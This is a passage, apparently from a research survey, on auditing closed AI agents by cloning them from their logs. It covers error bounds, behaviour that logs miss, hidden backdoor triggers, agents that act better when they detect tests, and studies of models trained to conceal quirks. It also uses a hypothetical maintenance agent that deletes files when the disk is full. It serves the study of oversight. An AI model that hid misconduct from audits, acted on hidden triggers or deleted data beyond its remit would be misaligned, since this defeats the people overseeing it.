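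A candidate that deviates from the original in 2% of episodes has a 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about two in a billion, of matching it in all 1,000 logged episodes. Among a million candidates, the chance that any such candidate survives this check is below 0.2%. The auditor can therefore be almost sure that a survivor agrees with the original from start to finish in at least 98% of episodes, whether an episode has 5 steps or 500. In general, with K candidates and n episodes, a survivor deviates in at most about ln(K/δ)/n of episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ.

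The T²ε bound holds for any given ε. But its worst case in the file-deleting example was a clone that opened the wrong directory at the start of half its episodes, and 1,000 logged first commands would have ruled that clone out. A clone that fits those logs still hasn't learned what to do in the wrong directory, but it almost never opens it.

Real clones rarely fit their logs perfectly, and many originals act at random. For these cases Foster and colleagues use the usual cloning loss for discrete actions, known as the logarithmic loss. Added up over an episode, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the clone gives to all the logged actions together. Minimising it therefore selects the clone under which the logged episodes are most probable as wholes. If an exact copy exists, then with probability at least 1 − δ

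D² ≤ 2 ln(K/δ)/n

D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart the clone's and the original's probability distributions over episodes are. It is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible episodes, where p and q are an episode's probabilities under the clone and the original. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. If the original is deterministic, the clone's expected reward is at most 4RD² below the original's, where R is the maximum total reward of an episode.

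Episode length can re-enter through R or K. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R equals T. If the clone uses a separate policy for each step, ln K grows in proportion to T, because every extra step multiplies the number of possible combinations. A language model avoids this by using the same parameters at every step. For deterministic originals, Foster and colleagues give these limits on the lost reward, leaving out constants:

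| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R ln K / n | T R ln K₁ / n |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step (R = T) | T ln K / n | T² ln K₁ / n |

K₁ is the largest number of candidates at any single step. The quadratic growth remains only in the bottom right cell.

A language model usually samples its actions at random, so one unexpected action in the logs doesn't rule out a candidate. The limit on lost reward then shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so reducing it tenfold requires 100 times as many episodes. If the total reward is at most R, the limit is about R√(ln K / n), which still doesn't depend on T. If every step can earn a reward, the limit is about T√(ln K / n), so the number of episodes needed to keep it constant grows with T². If the original agent acts almost deterministically, the limit shrinks at a rate closer to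 1/n.

These results also narrow the case for DAgger. When an exact copy exists and all steps share parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of querying the original beats plain cloning on every problem. Queries can still help on particular problems, such as one where the original's first action is very hard to imitate but correcting a wrong first action is easy to learn.

### What this gives an auditor

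A question such as "did this episode contain a forbidden deletion?" has R = 1, because the answer is scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, however long the episode is. Under the assumptions above, the error in the answer does not have to grow with the horizon.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, make the connection exact for agents whose state includes the whole history. Take every possible way of scoring episodes with R = 1, and find the one on which clone and original differ most. That difference equals the total variation distance between their distributions of episodes. One number therefore limits the error on every yes-or-no question about an episode, in both directions. Since this distance is at most D, an original that acts at random satisfies

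|P(violation under the clone) − P(violation under the original)| ≤ √(2 ln(K/δ)/n)

With a million candidates and δ = 5%, the margin is 18 percentage points for 1,000 logged episodes and 1.8 points for 100,000. The margin applies only to situations that arise as often as they did in the logs.

Simply counting violations in the 1,000 logged episodes would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at the same confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

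A million candidates is also a tiny model class. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that ln K is about 11 billion, so the formula gives no useful limit for any realistic number of logs. Finer measures of a class's complexity give tighter limits for simple models. For large neural networks, the theory gives a reason to expect that longer episodes needn't be worse, but it doesn't show that the error is small.

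### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the episode length from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. Each clone started from random weights but had the same architecture as its original, so an exact copy was possible. The researchers rescaled the rewards so that longer episodes didn't have higher total rewards.

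In Walker2d, the lost reward hardly changed with episode length. In Beamrider, longer episodes helped. The researchers suspect this is because each longer episode supplies more training data.

Text generation gave a different result. A small GPT-2-type transformer learned to complete sequences of brackets so that every open bracket closed in the right order, and a second transformer with the same architecture cloned it. The clone lost more reward as the number of symbols to complete increased. The researchers attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy, which makes the task harder as well as longer. In support of this, a measure based on the size of the original's weights also rose with length. Longer tasks for a software agent may well be harder in the same way.

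All of these tests measured reward, not fidelity, but one result from Walker2d is still useful to an auditor. The held-out logarithmic loss closely tracked the reward in rollouts over a training run, whereas clones trained with squared error earned quite different rewards even when their held-out losses were about the same.

### When no exact copy exists

An auditor who clones a large commercial model with a smaller open one probably can't copy it exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied this situation for next-token prediction, the training method behind language models, and found that minimizing the logarithmic loss can select a bad clone even when the class of candidate models contains a good one. In their example, the best available clone has a squared distance D² of at most some small number, while the selected clone's is larger by a factor proportional to T.

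An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose the original tosses a fair coin between two equivalent commands at each of 50 steps, and the auditor has two candidates:

- Clone A copies the original perfectly in 99% of episodes. In the other 1%, it gives every logged command only a tenth of the probability that the original gave it.
- Clone B chooses the first command 60% of the time at every step of every episode.

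Compared with a perfect copy, A adds 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023, to the average loss per step. B adds 0.020, so minimising the loss selects B. But for any yes-or-no question about an episode, the probability of a yes differs by at most 1 percentage point between A and the original. B's small bias adds up over the episode, so B chooses the first command at least 28 times in about 76% of episodes, against 24% for the original.

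Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the logs contain enough information to avoid this growth. A method called the ρ-estimator compares candidate clones by the probabilities they assign to whole episodes, and it finds one whose D² is within a constant factor of the best available, whatever the episode length. It is impractical for large models because it must search over pairs of candidates. Any method that only adds up losses for individual steps can incur the factor of T. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better in general for a simplified kind of language model. Their proof about step-by-step losses relies on an example in which the best clone is extremely close to the original, and they leave open whether the same limit holds when the best clone is further away.

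With the logarithmic loss, the error can grow by more than a factor of T if the clone gives some logged actions a much lower probability than the original did. The paper's remedy mixes the original's probabilities into the loss, but an auditor who has only logs usually doesn't have those probabilities.

Because the factor of T applies to D², the margin on a violation's probability grows with the square root of T. For a language model, T is the number of tokens, not commands. Fifty commands of 100 tokens each make 5,000 tokens, and the square root of 5,000 is about 71. If the best available clone had a D of 0.001, the margin for the clone that training finds could be about 7 percentage points, ignoring constants.

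*Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures the mismatch in a way that is easier to interpret. For deterministic policies, it uses the probability that the best available clone deviates from the original anywhere in an episode, taking the higher of the values for two environments. This suits an auditor who moves a clone from the company's servers to a test machine, but the auditor can estimate the probability from logs only for the company's servers.

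Noise in the logs can make the number of logs needed grow exponentially with T, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise looks like. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a learner that sees the original acting with random noise but must match its behaviour without the noise. If noise replaces 10% of actions, only about 0.5% of 50-step episodes are free of it. For 50 steps, the growth factor is about 240 at 10% noise and over 100,000 at 20%. If the learner can query the noisy original, the number grows only polynomially.

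An auditor who wants to copy the agent as it ran avoids this problem, because the randomness is part of the behaviour under audit. The problem returns if the logs come from a version with a high sampling temperature (more random choices) and the auditor is studying a version with a low one.

### Continuous actions

The results so far treat an action as either the same or different, which works for commands and tokens. But a cloned steering angle will almost never equal the original's exactly, so the clone counts as wrong at almost every step, even if each angle is within a hundredth of a degree.

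*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures error as a distance instead, and proves that it can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. This is consistent with the quadratic bound, because ε in that bound is the rate of disagreement, which would be close to 1 when actions are continuous.

The growth occurs even in systems that look safe. The main result assumes that the effect of a disturbance dies out exponentially fast, both when nobody controls the system and when the original agent does. It also assumes that the original is deterministic and smooth, so similar states lead to similar actions. The clone must be "simple", meaning that it reacts smoothly to the current state alone and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. On some problems of this kind, any method that produces simple clones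 can have an error in rollouts of T steps that is about 1.05^T times the error achievable on the logs, until it reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 11 for 50 steps and 17,000 for 200.

An example with two machines that respond differently to sideways drift shows why. The original controller never drifts in the relevant part of its logs, so the logs from both machines look the same. With one choice of numbers in the paper's construction, each step multiplies any drift by 1.5 + a on the first machine and by −0.875 + a on the second, where a is the strength of the controller's reaction to drift. The original controller uses a = −1.5 on the first machine and a = 0.875 on the second, which removes the drift in one step.

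The clone has no information about which machine it is controlling. Drift shrinks only if *a* is below −0.5 on the first machine and above −0.125 on the second, and no single value satisfies both. The best compromise multiplies drift by about 1.19 per step on either machine, so a tiny error grows more than 5,000-fold over 50 steps.

Both machines settle down on their own, so a clone that did nothing would have been safe. But the clone must copy the reactions in the logs, and on the first machine those reactions cancel the interaction that would have damped the drift.

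Simchowitz and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation built on this idea. As they trained an ordinary neural-network clone, its error on held-out data fell while its error in rollouts rose. Feeding the system random inputs worked better in the long run than any of the learned clones.

Action chunking and diffusion policies both avoid the exponential growth in this construction. With action chunking, the clone commits to several actions at a time without looking at the state in between. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually removing noise and can vary its randomness from state to state. In the simulation, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and adding chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. Ordinary cloning is also enough if the original's states are spread widely in every direction, because the logs then include examples of how it handles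 drift. The clone's error then grows at most in proportion to T. If the system is unstable without control, there are some problems on which every method that uses only the original's logs fails.

### Chunking, added noise and rounding

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turned two of these exceptions into general guarantees. They measure how far the clone's path strays from the original's when both start at the same point, which is closer to measuring fidelity than comparing rewards is. If disturbances die out without any control, carrying out actions in chunks above a modest length keeps this distance within a constant factor of the clone's error on the logs, however long the episode. The clone has to carry out each chunk in full without using new observations, because predicting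 several actions and using only the first doesn't help.

In their experiments, slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. But chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal without the same built-in stability.

For unstable systems, one method disturbs the original while it works and records how it responds. Half of the training episodes are ordinary. The other half add noise to each action as the machine carries it out, but the log records the action the original intended. The error then grows at most in proportion to T, if the system is smooth and the original can recover from small disturbances. In tests on HalfCheetah, training on one round of this data worked about as well as methods that query the original repeatedly. An auditor who has only finished logs can't use this method, because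 it requires running the original.

Another approach is to turn continuous actions into discrete ones, as many robot models built on transformers do. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse the rounding error ε_q that this introduces. For stable systems and suitably smooth random policies, they limit the lost reward to about

T√(ln K / n) + T²ε_q

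Collecting more logs shrinks only the first term. The rounding method also matters. Dividing each action's range into fixed bins keeps every rounding error small. A clone that uses a learned set of codes can have a small average rounding error on the logs and still lose a fixed amount of reward at every step of a rollout, because a slight change of state may switch it to a very different action. One proposal for reducing the rounding term to Tε_q is to have the clone plan its actions in a learned model of the environment, starting from the real first state, and then carry them out without observing the states it reaches.

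These remedies improve a robot's performance, but they can make a clone a less faithful stand-in for the agent being audited. If the file-deleting agent checks each command's output before issuing the next, a clone that issues four commands at a time does not reproduce that behavior.

### Which assumptions fit a closed language-model agent

The results look contradictory mainly because they rest on different assumptions. "Closed" here means the auditor has the agent's logs but not its weights or action probabilities.

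| Result | Main assumptions | Effect of longer episodes | Fit to a closed language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Per-step error ε on the original's states | Total cost can grow with T², the margin on a violation with T | Fits, if the auditor can estimate ε |
| Spencer and colleagues, Goldilocks regime | No exact copy, but the original visits every state the clone does | Total cost can grow with T, multiplied by Cu | Poor, because C is probably huge |
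| Foster and colleagues, R = 1 | Exact copy possible, logarithmic loss, shared parameters | None | Good except for the exact copy |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | No exact copy, logarithmic loss, no logged action far too improbable under the clone | Margin on a violation can grow with √T, counted in tokens | Probably the closest |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, smooth and simple clone | Error can grow exponentially | Poor, because tokens are discrete |
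| Zhang and colleagues, chunking | Continuous actions, system stable without control | None beyond a constant factor | Poor |
| Zhang and colleagues, added noise | Continuous actions, smooth system, noisy runs of the original | Error grows at most with T | Poor, and needs the original |
| Cao and Xie | Rounded continuous actions, stable system, smooth policies | Rounding error can grow with T² | Poor |

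A language-model agent writes discrete tokens and uses the same parameters at every step. Its auditor can train the clone with the logarithmic loss and ask yes-or-no questions about whole episodes. The most favourable theory then has one doubtful assumption, realizability. A closed model may be larger than any model the auditor can train, or may use a longer history than the clone can. The assumption is more plausible when a developer clones its own agent, starting from the same base model.

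An auditor can't easily test realizability from the logs. If the clone's held-out loss stops improving as the logs grow, the model class may be too limited, or the original may be acting at random, which even a perfect copy can't predict. The auditor can't tell these explanations apart without the original's probabilities.

A more direct check is to run the clone on the same mix of tasks as in the logs and compare how often events such as deletions, repeated commands or early stops occur in each. A difference too large to be due to chance shows that the clone is unfaithful, if the test environment matches the logged one. Agreement is weaker evidence that the clone is faithful, because it may still differ on events the auditor didn't compare.

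## Theory: behaviour that logs cannot reveal

A clone could match the original agent in every logged situation and still be wrong about what the agent would do in an unlogged one, such as when the disk is full. This can happen even if no errors compound, because the same logs may fit several agents that would act differently in that situation.

### Two originals, one set of logs

Two maintenance agents might behave identically as long as the disk has free space. When the disk is full and the user is away, one stops and waits, while the other deletes files until there is room. If the disk never filled up during logging, both agents would leave the same logs, and an auditor would get the same clone from either, apart from chance in training.

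If that clone deletes files with probability q when the disk is full, its error is q for the cautious agent and 1 − q for the reckless one. At least one of these errors is 50 percentage points or more, whatever q is.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this for behavioural tests. In simplified form, the probability of an interaction with observations o₁, o₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, … is the product over all steps of

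P(oᵢ | history so far) × π(aᵢ | history so far, oᵢ)

The environment determines the first factor, and the agent determines the second. If two agents have the same second factor in every history that a test can produce, every possible result is equally likely under both, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart better than chance, even with more data of the same kind. Santos-Grueiro compares this to software testing, which checks only the paths through a program that the tests run.

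With unlimited logs and perfect fitting, the clone's per-step error ε is zero, and so is the T²ε bound, but if the disk was never full in the logs, the bound doesn't cover what the clone does when it is. DAgger, which queries the original agent in situations the clone reaches, doesn't help if the clone runs only in ordinary traffic, because nobody then asks the original about a full disk. Assuming realizability, meaning that the model class contains an exact copy of the original, doesn't help either. A class rich enough to contain the reckless agent probably contains the cautious one too, and both fit logs in which the disk never fills.

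### Situations that tests rarely or never reach

Liu (2026), in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, applies this to claims that an agent is safe to deploy. An evaluator sees transcripts from a fixed testing procedure and wants to conclude that the risk in deployment is below some limit. Let B be a set of bad situations on which the claim depends, such as a full disk with nobody to ask. If the procedure never reaches B, and nothing restricts how the agent may behave there, a safe agent and an unsafe one can produce transcripts with the same probabilities. The evaluator can then reach a false conclusion without making a statistical mistake.

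Suppose instead that each test episode reaches B with a small probability p. Liu shows that the number of episodes needed to reliably detect the unsafe agent grows at least in proportion to 1/p. According to Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), reaching B at least once with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/p independent episodes. If p is 1 in 10,000, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 episodes. An auditor with 1,000 logged episodes has a 9.5% chance of having at least one that reached B, and so will usually be no better off than if B were unreachable.

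A situation that is rare in the logs may be common later. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test mostly without snow, and that somebody then buys in a region where nearly every trip is snowy. The maintenance agent might likewise move from a company with plenty of storage to a customer whose disks are always full. Let δ be the share of deployment episodes that involve the situation, L the difference in failure rate there between a safe agent and an unsafe one, and m the number of test episodes. For any method of estimating the failure rate in deployment, the average error in the worst case is at least

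(δL/4)(1 − p)^m

With p at 1 in 10,000, 1,000 tests, and δ and L both equal to 1, this is about 23 percentage points.

Liu uses the term "bridge assumptions" for whatever links the tested histories to those in deployment. The evaluator might extend the tests until they reach B, restrict how the agent can behave, or bring in trusted evidence that doesn't come from behaviour. A clone is not a bridge by itself, because an auditor who relies on its behaviour in B is assuming that the original generalises from familiar situations as the clone does.

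### What 30,000 clean episodes establish

Suppose the company has logs of 30,000 independent episodes and none contains a forbidden deletion. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a rule for such cases. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Here that limit is about 1 in 10,000, so an agent at the limit would make a forbidden deletion in about 100 of every million episodes.

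*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula. The limit is the rate π at which n clean cases in a row would have a probability of only α, so it solves (1 − π)^n = α and equals 1 − α^(1/n). This also works for small numbers, which matters when the auditor asks about a particular situation. If the disk is nearly full in 1% of episodes, and the user is independently away in 1%, the same logs give very different limits:

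| Situation | Expected clean episodes in the logs | 95% upper limit on the deletion rate |
|---|---|---|
| All logged traffic | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Disk nearly full | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Disk nearly full and user away | 3 | 63% |
| Disk completely full | 0 | No limit |

The first limit applies only to traffic with the same mix of tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes reliability certificates for systems of agents and includes this restriction in their definition. Each certificate applies to one mix of tasks, one set of model versions and one arrangement of components, and lapses if any of them changes.

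The episodes must also be independent. If the 30,000 episodes are really 300 jobs, each repeated 100 times with the same outcome, they count as only 300 episodes and the limit rises to 1 in 100. The search for deletions must also have been thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the episodes are independent but the monitor catches only half of all deletions, the limit doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000.

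Running a clone can't tighten these limits. If a clone trained on these logs ran for a million clean episodes, its rate would be below about 3 in a million, but the limit for the original would still be 1 in 10,000. This is because the original has no influence on the clone once the logs are fixed. Any tighter limit would require assuming that the clone fills the gaps in the logs as the original would.

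### Causes missing from the logs

Even very large logs can mislead if the original agent acted on information they omit. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that the usual imitation methods assume the learner can observe everything the expert used. If the logs omit the system prompt, for example, a clone may act at random where the original followed a rule. A clone can also predict the logged actions perfectly for the wrong reason, which is harder to notice.

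Suppose a monitoring service sends the agent storage alerts through a channel that the company doesn't log, and the agent deletes old files whenever an alert arrives. The service also prints a maintenance notice in the terminal with each alert, and the logs include the notice. The clone learns to delete files when it sees the notice, and it matches every held-out action. The auditor tests the clone on a machine that always displays the notice but never sends an alert. The clone deletes files in every episode, although the original would have deleted none.

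The alert is a confounder, a hidden cause that makes two other things occur together. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an eastward gust makes a visible cue point east and the expert turn right. The imitator can't observe the gust, so it learns that the expert turns right whenever the cue points east. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), the hidden cause is the sound of car horns, which the driver hears but a dataset of images lacks.

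This is another case in which two different original agents would produce the same logs. If alerts and notices always appear together, the logs can't show which of them the agent responds to.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes causes that only the expert observes from noise hidden from both expert and imitator. Its method uses earlier parts of each trajectory to separate real influences on the action from shared noise. The method did better than existing causal methods in simulated control tasks, which are much simpler than a software agent's work.

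A cause missing from the logs doesn't always prevent imitation. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) considers an imitator that can't see the speed limit. Imitating the driver is impossible in general, but it becomes possible if the car has automatic cruise control, because the driver's actions then no longer depend on the limit. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give a test for cases like this that uses a diagram of what influences what to determine whether imitation is feasible. A company could supply part of such a diagram by checking its code to see whether storage alerts reach the agent. The test determines whether the imitator can perform suitably, but an auditor also needs the clone to reproduce the original's misconduct.

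### Hidden triggers

Some models behave normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a phrase, a date or a customer's name. Someone may have planted this response during training (a backdoor), or the model may have picked it up by accident. If the trigger never appears in the logs, the clone has no example of the response to learn from. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) cites two studies in which simple, rare triggers did not pass to a student model that had never encountered them, though specially designed triggers could.

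Searching the clone more thoroughly doesn't help much. Even if one of a million test inputs contains the trigger, the clone probably never learned the response. Searching the original could work, but Srivastava proves that it can be very hard. If a random-looking rule selects the fraction p of inputs that set off the behaviour, then m queries find one of those inputs with probability at most mp, however the auditor chooses the queries. With p at one in a million, 1,000 queries have at most a 0.1% chance of finding one.

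A trigger can also be an ordinary feature of the environment. Santos-Grueiro imagines a grid in which an agent must cross a bridge near lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a risky shortcut when it sees few of them. All three behave safely in the tests. An auditor with a clone trained on those test runs couldn't tell whether the original is safe, or whether a later failure would come from poor skill or a different aim.

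A clone may lack the original's hidden abilities as well as its hidden responses. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) took models trained to suppress an ability, such as Korean or multiplication and division, and trained students with random starting weights to imitate them. The students' outward behaviour matched the original models', but they learned the suppressed ability much more slowly under further training. An auditor who uses a clone to test how easily somebody could restore a dangerous ability may therefore underestimate the risk.

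### Reactions to being tested

An agent might detect a staged test and behave better than it does in real use. A clone trained on the agent's deployment logs might still behave in that test as the agent does in real use, because that is where the logs come from. This is only a hypothesis for now.

A perfect clone would also copy the original's reaction to tests, so the method only works if the clone copies the misconduct but not the tendency to hide it. An auditor can't confirm this from deployment logs. Those logs contain no tests, so an original that becomes careful during tests and one that never does can produce the same logs. If the original saves its misconduct for rare opportunities, the logs may contain none for the clone to copy. A clone built on a language model may also react to tests because of its own earlier training.

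The most relevant evidence comes from Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They used 14 models that each had a hidden quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to disclose it. They then trained student models on these models' answers to ordinary chat questions. When a prompt pressed for disclosure, the original models disclosed their quirks 22% of the time on average, and the students did so 65% of the time, measured at the point in training where each student's rate was highest. Removing answers that openly displayed the quirk from the training data made no significant difference, but the increase largely disappeared when the student had a different base model from the original.

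For some quirks, confessions rose early in training and then declined. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the student learns the quirk first and learns to conceal it later. If so, training a clone for longer could make it more faithful but less useful for eliciting confessions.

The quirky models had learned to deny their quirks, not to recognise audits. The researchers did not test whether student models would fail to learn the original's skill at evading audits, because no available model depends on such a skill reliably enough. Their main students also learned from the probabilities the original gave to alternative tokens, which deployment logs rarely include.

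A more direct approach is to make tests resemble real use. Santos-Grueiro shows that if tests and deployment are equally likely, the total variation distance between an agent's behaviour in the two is at most √(2I), where I is the information, in natural-log units, that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested or deployed. For example, if a certain file name appears in 50% of tests and 40% of deployment episodes and nothing else differs, I is about 0.005 and the distance is at most 0.1. But an auditor estimating I can only include the differences they know about, and the agent may notice others.

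### Grounds for extrapolating

A few tests can show that a car is safe to drive in many other situations, because cars behave similarly enough across situations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) accepts this reasoning for cars but argues that nobody can assume the same of AI agents. An auditor therefore needs a specific reason to rule out either the cautious agent or the reckless one.

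Knowledge of how the system works can provide such an assumption. If the operating system blocks the agent from deleting files, the agent can't delete them however full the disk is. The auditor would have to confirm that the block covers every way of deleting files, including scripts the agent writes and runs. Assumptions about the model are harder to defend. The logs in the table contain 300 episodes with a nearly full disk and about 300 with an absent user, but only three with both. If each condition affects the agent's choices separately, a clone could combine what it learned about each. But an agent might delete files only when both conditions hold, since nobody is there to refuse permission, and three episodes are too few to rule that out.

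A clone needs to extrapolate less when the logs are varied. The auditor would have to show that the logs contain the situation in question often enough, from the same version of the agent, with the causes of its actions recorded. Deliberate variation is especially useful. For example, if the company sometimes sent alerts without notices and notices without alerts, and logged both, a clone could learn which of them leads to deletions.

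Shared training is a third possible reason. A clone that starts from the same base model as the original, and has had much of the same training, might generalise in the same way. The auditor would have to establish that the behaviour comes from the shared training, and that neither the developer's later changes to the original nor the cloning altered it.

Some information about unlogged behaviour can pass between models even when they have different bases. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a Qwen model to accept risks to people when this served its task, and another to avoid them. They had both versions answer the same reasoning and knowledge questions, none about safety, and trained smaller models on only the correct answers. In scenarios that set an operational goal against a risk of harm, one small model avoided the harm 59% of the time after learning from the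 harm-avoiding teacher and 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The teachers' own rates were 56% and 25%.

This doesn't contradict the argument about two originals, because the teachers' answers were not identical. The teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions, often in ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of training shrank the gap between students by 29% for one small model and 59% for another. A log that contains only commands would probably lose many such traces. The effect was weaker with teachers from a second model family, and one small model showed almost no difference between them. Before relying on these traces, an auditor would have to show that the traces transfer reliably for the models and logs at hand, using originals whose behaviour is already known.

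The auditor can partly check any of these reasons by leaving one type of situation out of training, such as every episode with a nearly full disk, and testing whether the clone predicts the original's actions in those episodes. Xu and colleagues' parking model did much worse on a parking slot absent from its training data. If the clone passes this test for many types of situation, that gives some support for extrapolating to another, provided the original has no special response to it.

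## Experiments in games, driving and robotics

Most experiments with cloned drivers, game players and robots measure how well the clone does the task, not how closely it matches the original. They still help an auditor, because many report both how well a clone predicted held-out actions and what happened when it acted on its own. These results often conflict, and sometimes the clone that predicted the logs better did worse on its own.

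### ALVINN and the missing examples of recovery

In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version of the van-steering network in the late 1980s on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the steering direction that would bring the van back to the middle of the road. The network chose among 45 directions, and on new simulated images its choice was within two places of the correct one about 90% of the time. It then steered a real van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

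The simulated images showed the van at many positions and angles, so they included examples of how to return to the centre. Pomerleau warned that training on real driving would need such examples too. He faced this problem when he began to train the network on a human driver, which took only about five minutes. Pomerleau (1991) explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there.

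Pomerleau's remedy was to shift each camera image sideways in software, seven times left and seven times right in 25-centimetre steps, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off course. He then adjusted the driver's steering direction to correct for each shift. Networks trained this way drove on a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time. Pomerleau reports no comparison with a network trained without the shifted images, so these drives don't show how much the shifting contributed.

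Pomerleau's remedy of adding examples from shifted positions is less suitable for an auditor. The human never drove from those positions, so the steering directions there reflect how Pomerleau thought the van should recover. If the driver tended to overcorrect, the network would not learn that habit. An auditor could similarly add invented episodes to an agent's logs, in which a command fails and the agent fixes the problem. The clone would handle errors better, but it would learn to do so from the auditor's examples, which may not match how the deployed agent behaves.

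Pomerleau also had to stop the network from forgetting how to steer through curves during long straight stretches. He kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced 15 of them each time a new camera image arrived. He discarded the ten scenes the network already predicted best, then five more at random so that the driver's occasional steering mistakes would not build up in the store. An auditor cloning an agent would instead want to keep the agent's mistakes in the training data.

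### Karts that fall and a Mario that gets stuck

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger, which trains the clone on what the original would do in states the clone reaches, on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a human steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and the clone learned to predict the joystick position from a small version of the screen image. One lap gave about 1,000 screen images paired with joystick positions. The researchers trained the clone for 20 rounds, adding a lap of data each time, and counted how often the kart fell off the track.

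Training the plain clone on more of the human's laps did not improve it. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to steer back from the edge. DAgger added the same amount of data per round, but the human labelled images from the clone's own driving. After five rounds, the DAgger clone almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

In Super Mario Bros., the original was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of its actions. The clone received only features of the screen and its own recent actions, and chose which of four buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 examples, equal to about 33 completed stages. The plain clone again stopped improving, partly because Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its logs contained no examples of what to do right next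 to one.

In early rounds, DAgger's clones reached places where Mario got stuck. The planner supplied the actions it would have taken there, and the clones learned from them how to get free. The best clone travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, where a full stage is about 4,200 to 4,300. It came from a version of DAgger in which the planner chose some of the actions in the early rounds, which kept the data from filling up with examples of Mario stuck in one spot.

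Mario gets stuck because of the clone's errors. An auditor who had only the clone might report that the original gets stuck at obstacles, even though the original never touches them. A clone of the file-deleting agent could mislead the auditor in the same way if it mistyped a directory name and then repeated the failing command until the episode ended. If the situation is one the agent meets in ordinary use, the auditor can check the logs for similar stalls, but if it is new, the auditor has to test the original.

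Compounding errors matter more when the clone's own actions determine more of the state. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue. Training with the correct previous letter every time gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this only to 85.5%. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes could not change. A software agent is more like the program that played Mario, because its earlier commands produce most of what it reads later.

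### Copying the previous action

A clone can also fail by learning a shortcut from its logs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. It does well on held-out logs, but when it drives the car it doesn't brake for the pedestrian, because the light only comes on after braking has begun.

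Pomerleau had guarded against a similar shortcut in ALVINN. One input showed whether the road had been lighter than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output had to show the same for the current image. The two nearly always matched, so early in training he set the input at random to stop the network from copying it to the output.

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of clones on the same demonstrations for two control tasks and three Atari games. One clone in each pair also saw the original's previous action. In the Atari games, the researchers printed this action on the screen as a small number. All the clones had almost no error on held-out data. In MountainCar, Hopper and Pong, the clones that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward or never earned it. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action had a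 lower held-out loss but also a lower score.

They found the same pattern in results that Wang and colleagues had published for driving in a realistic video game. Two clones had the same architecture, but only one saw the car's recent path:

| | Without the recent path | With the recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
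| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

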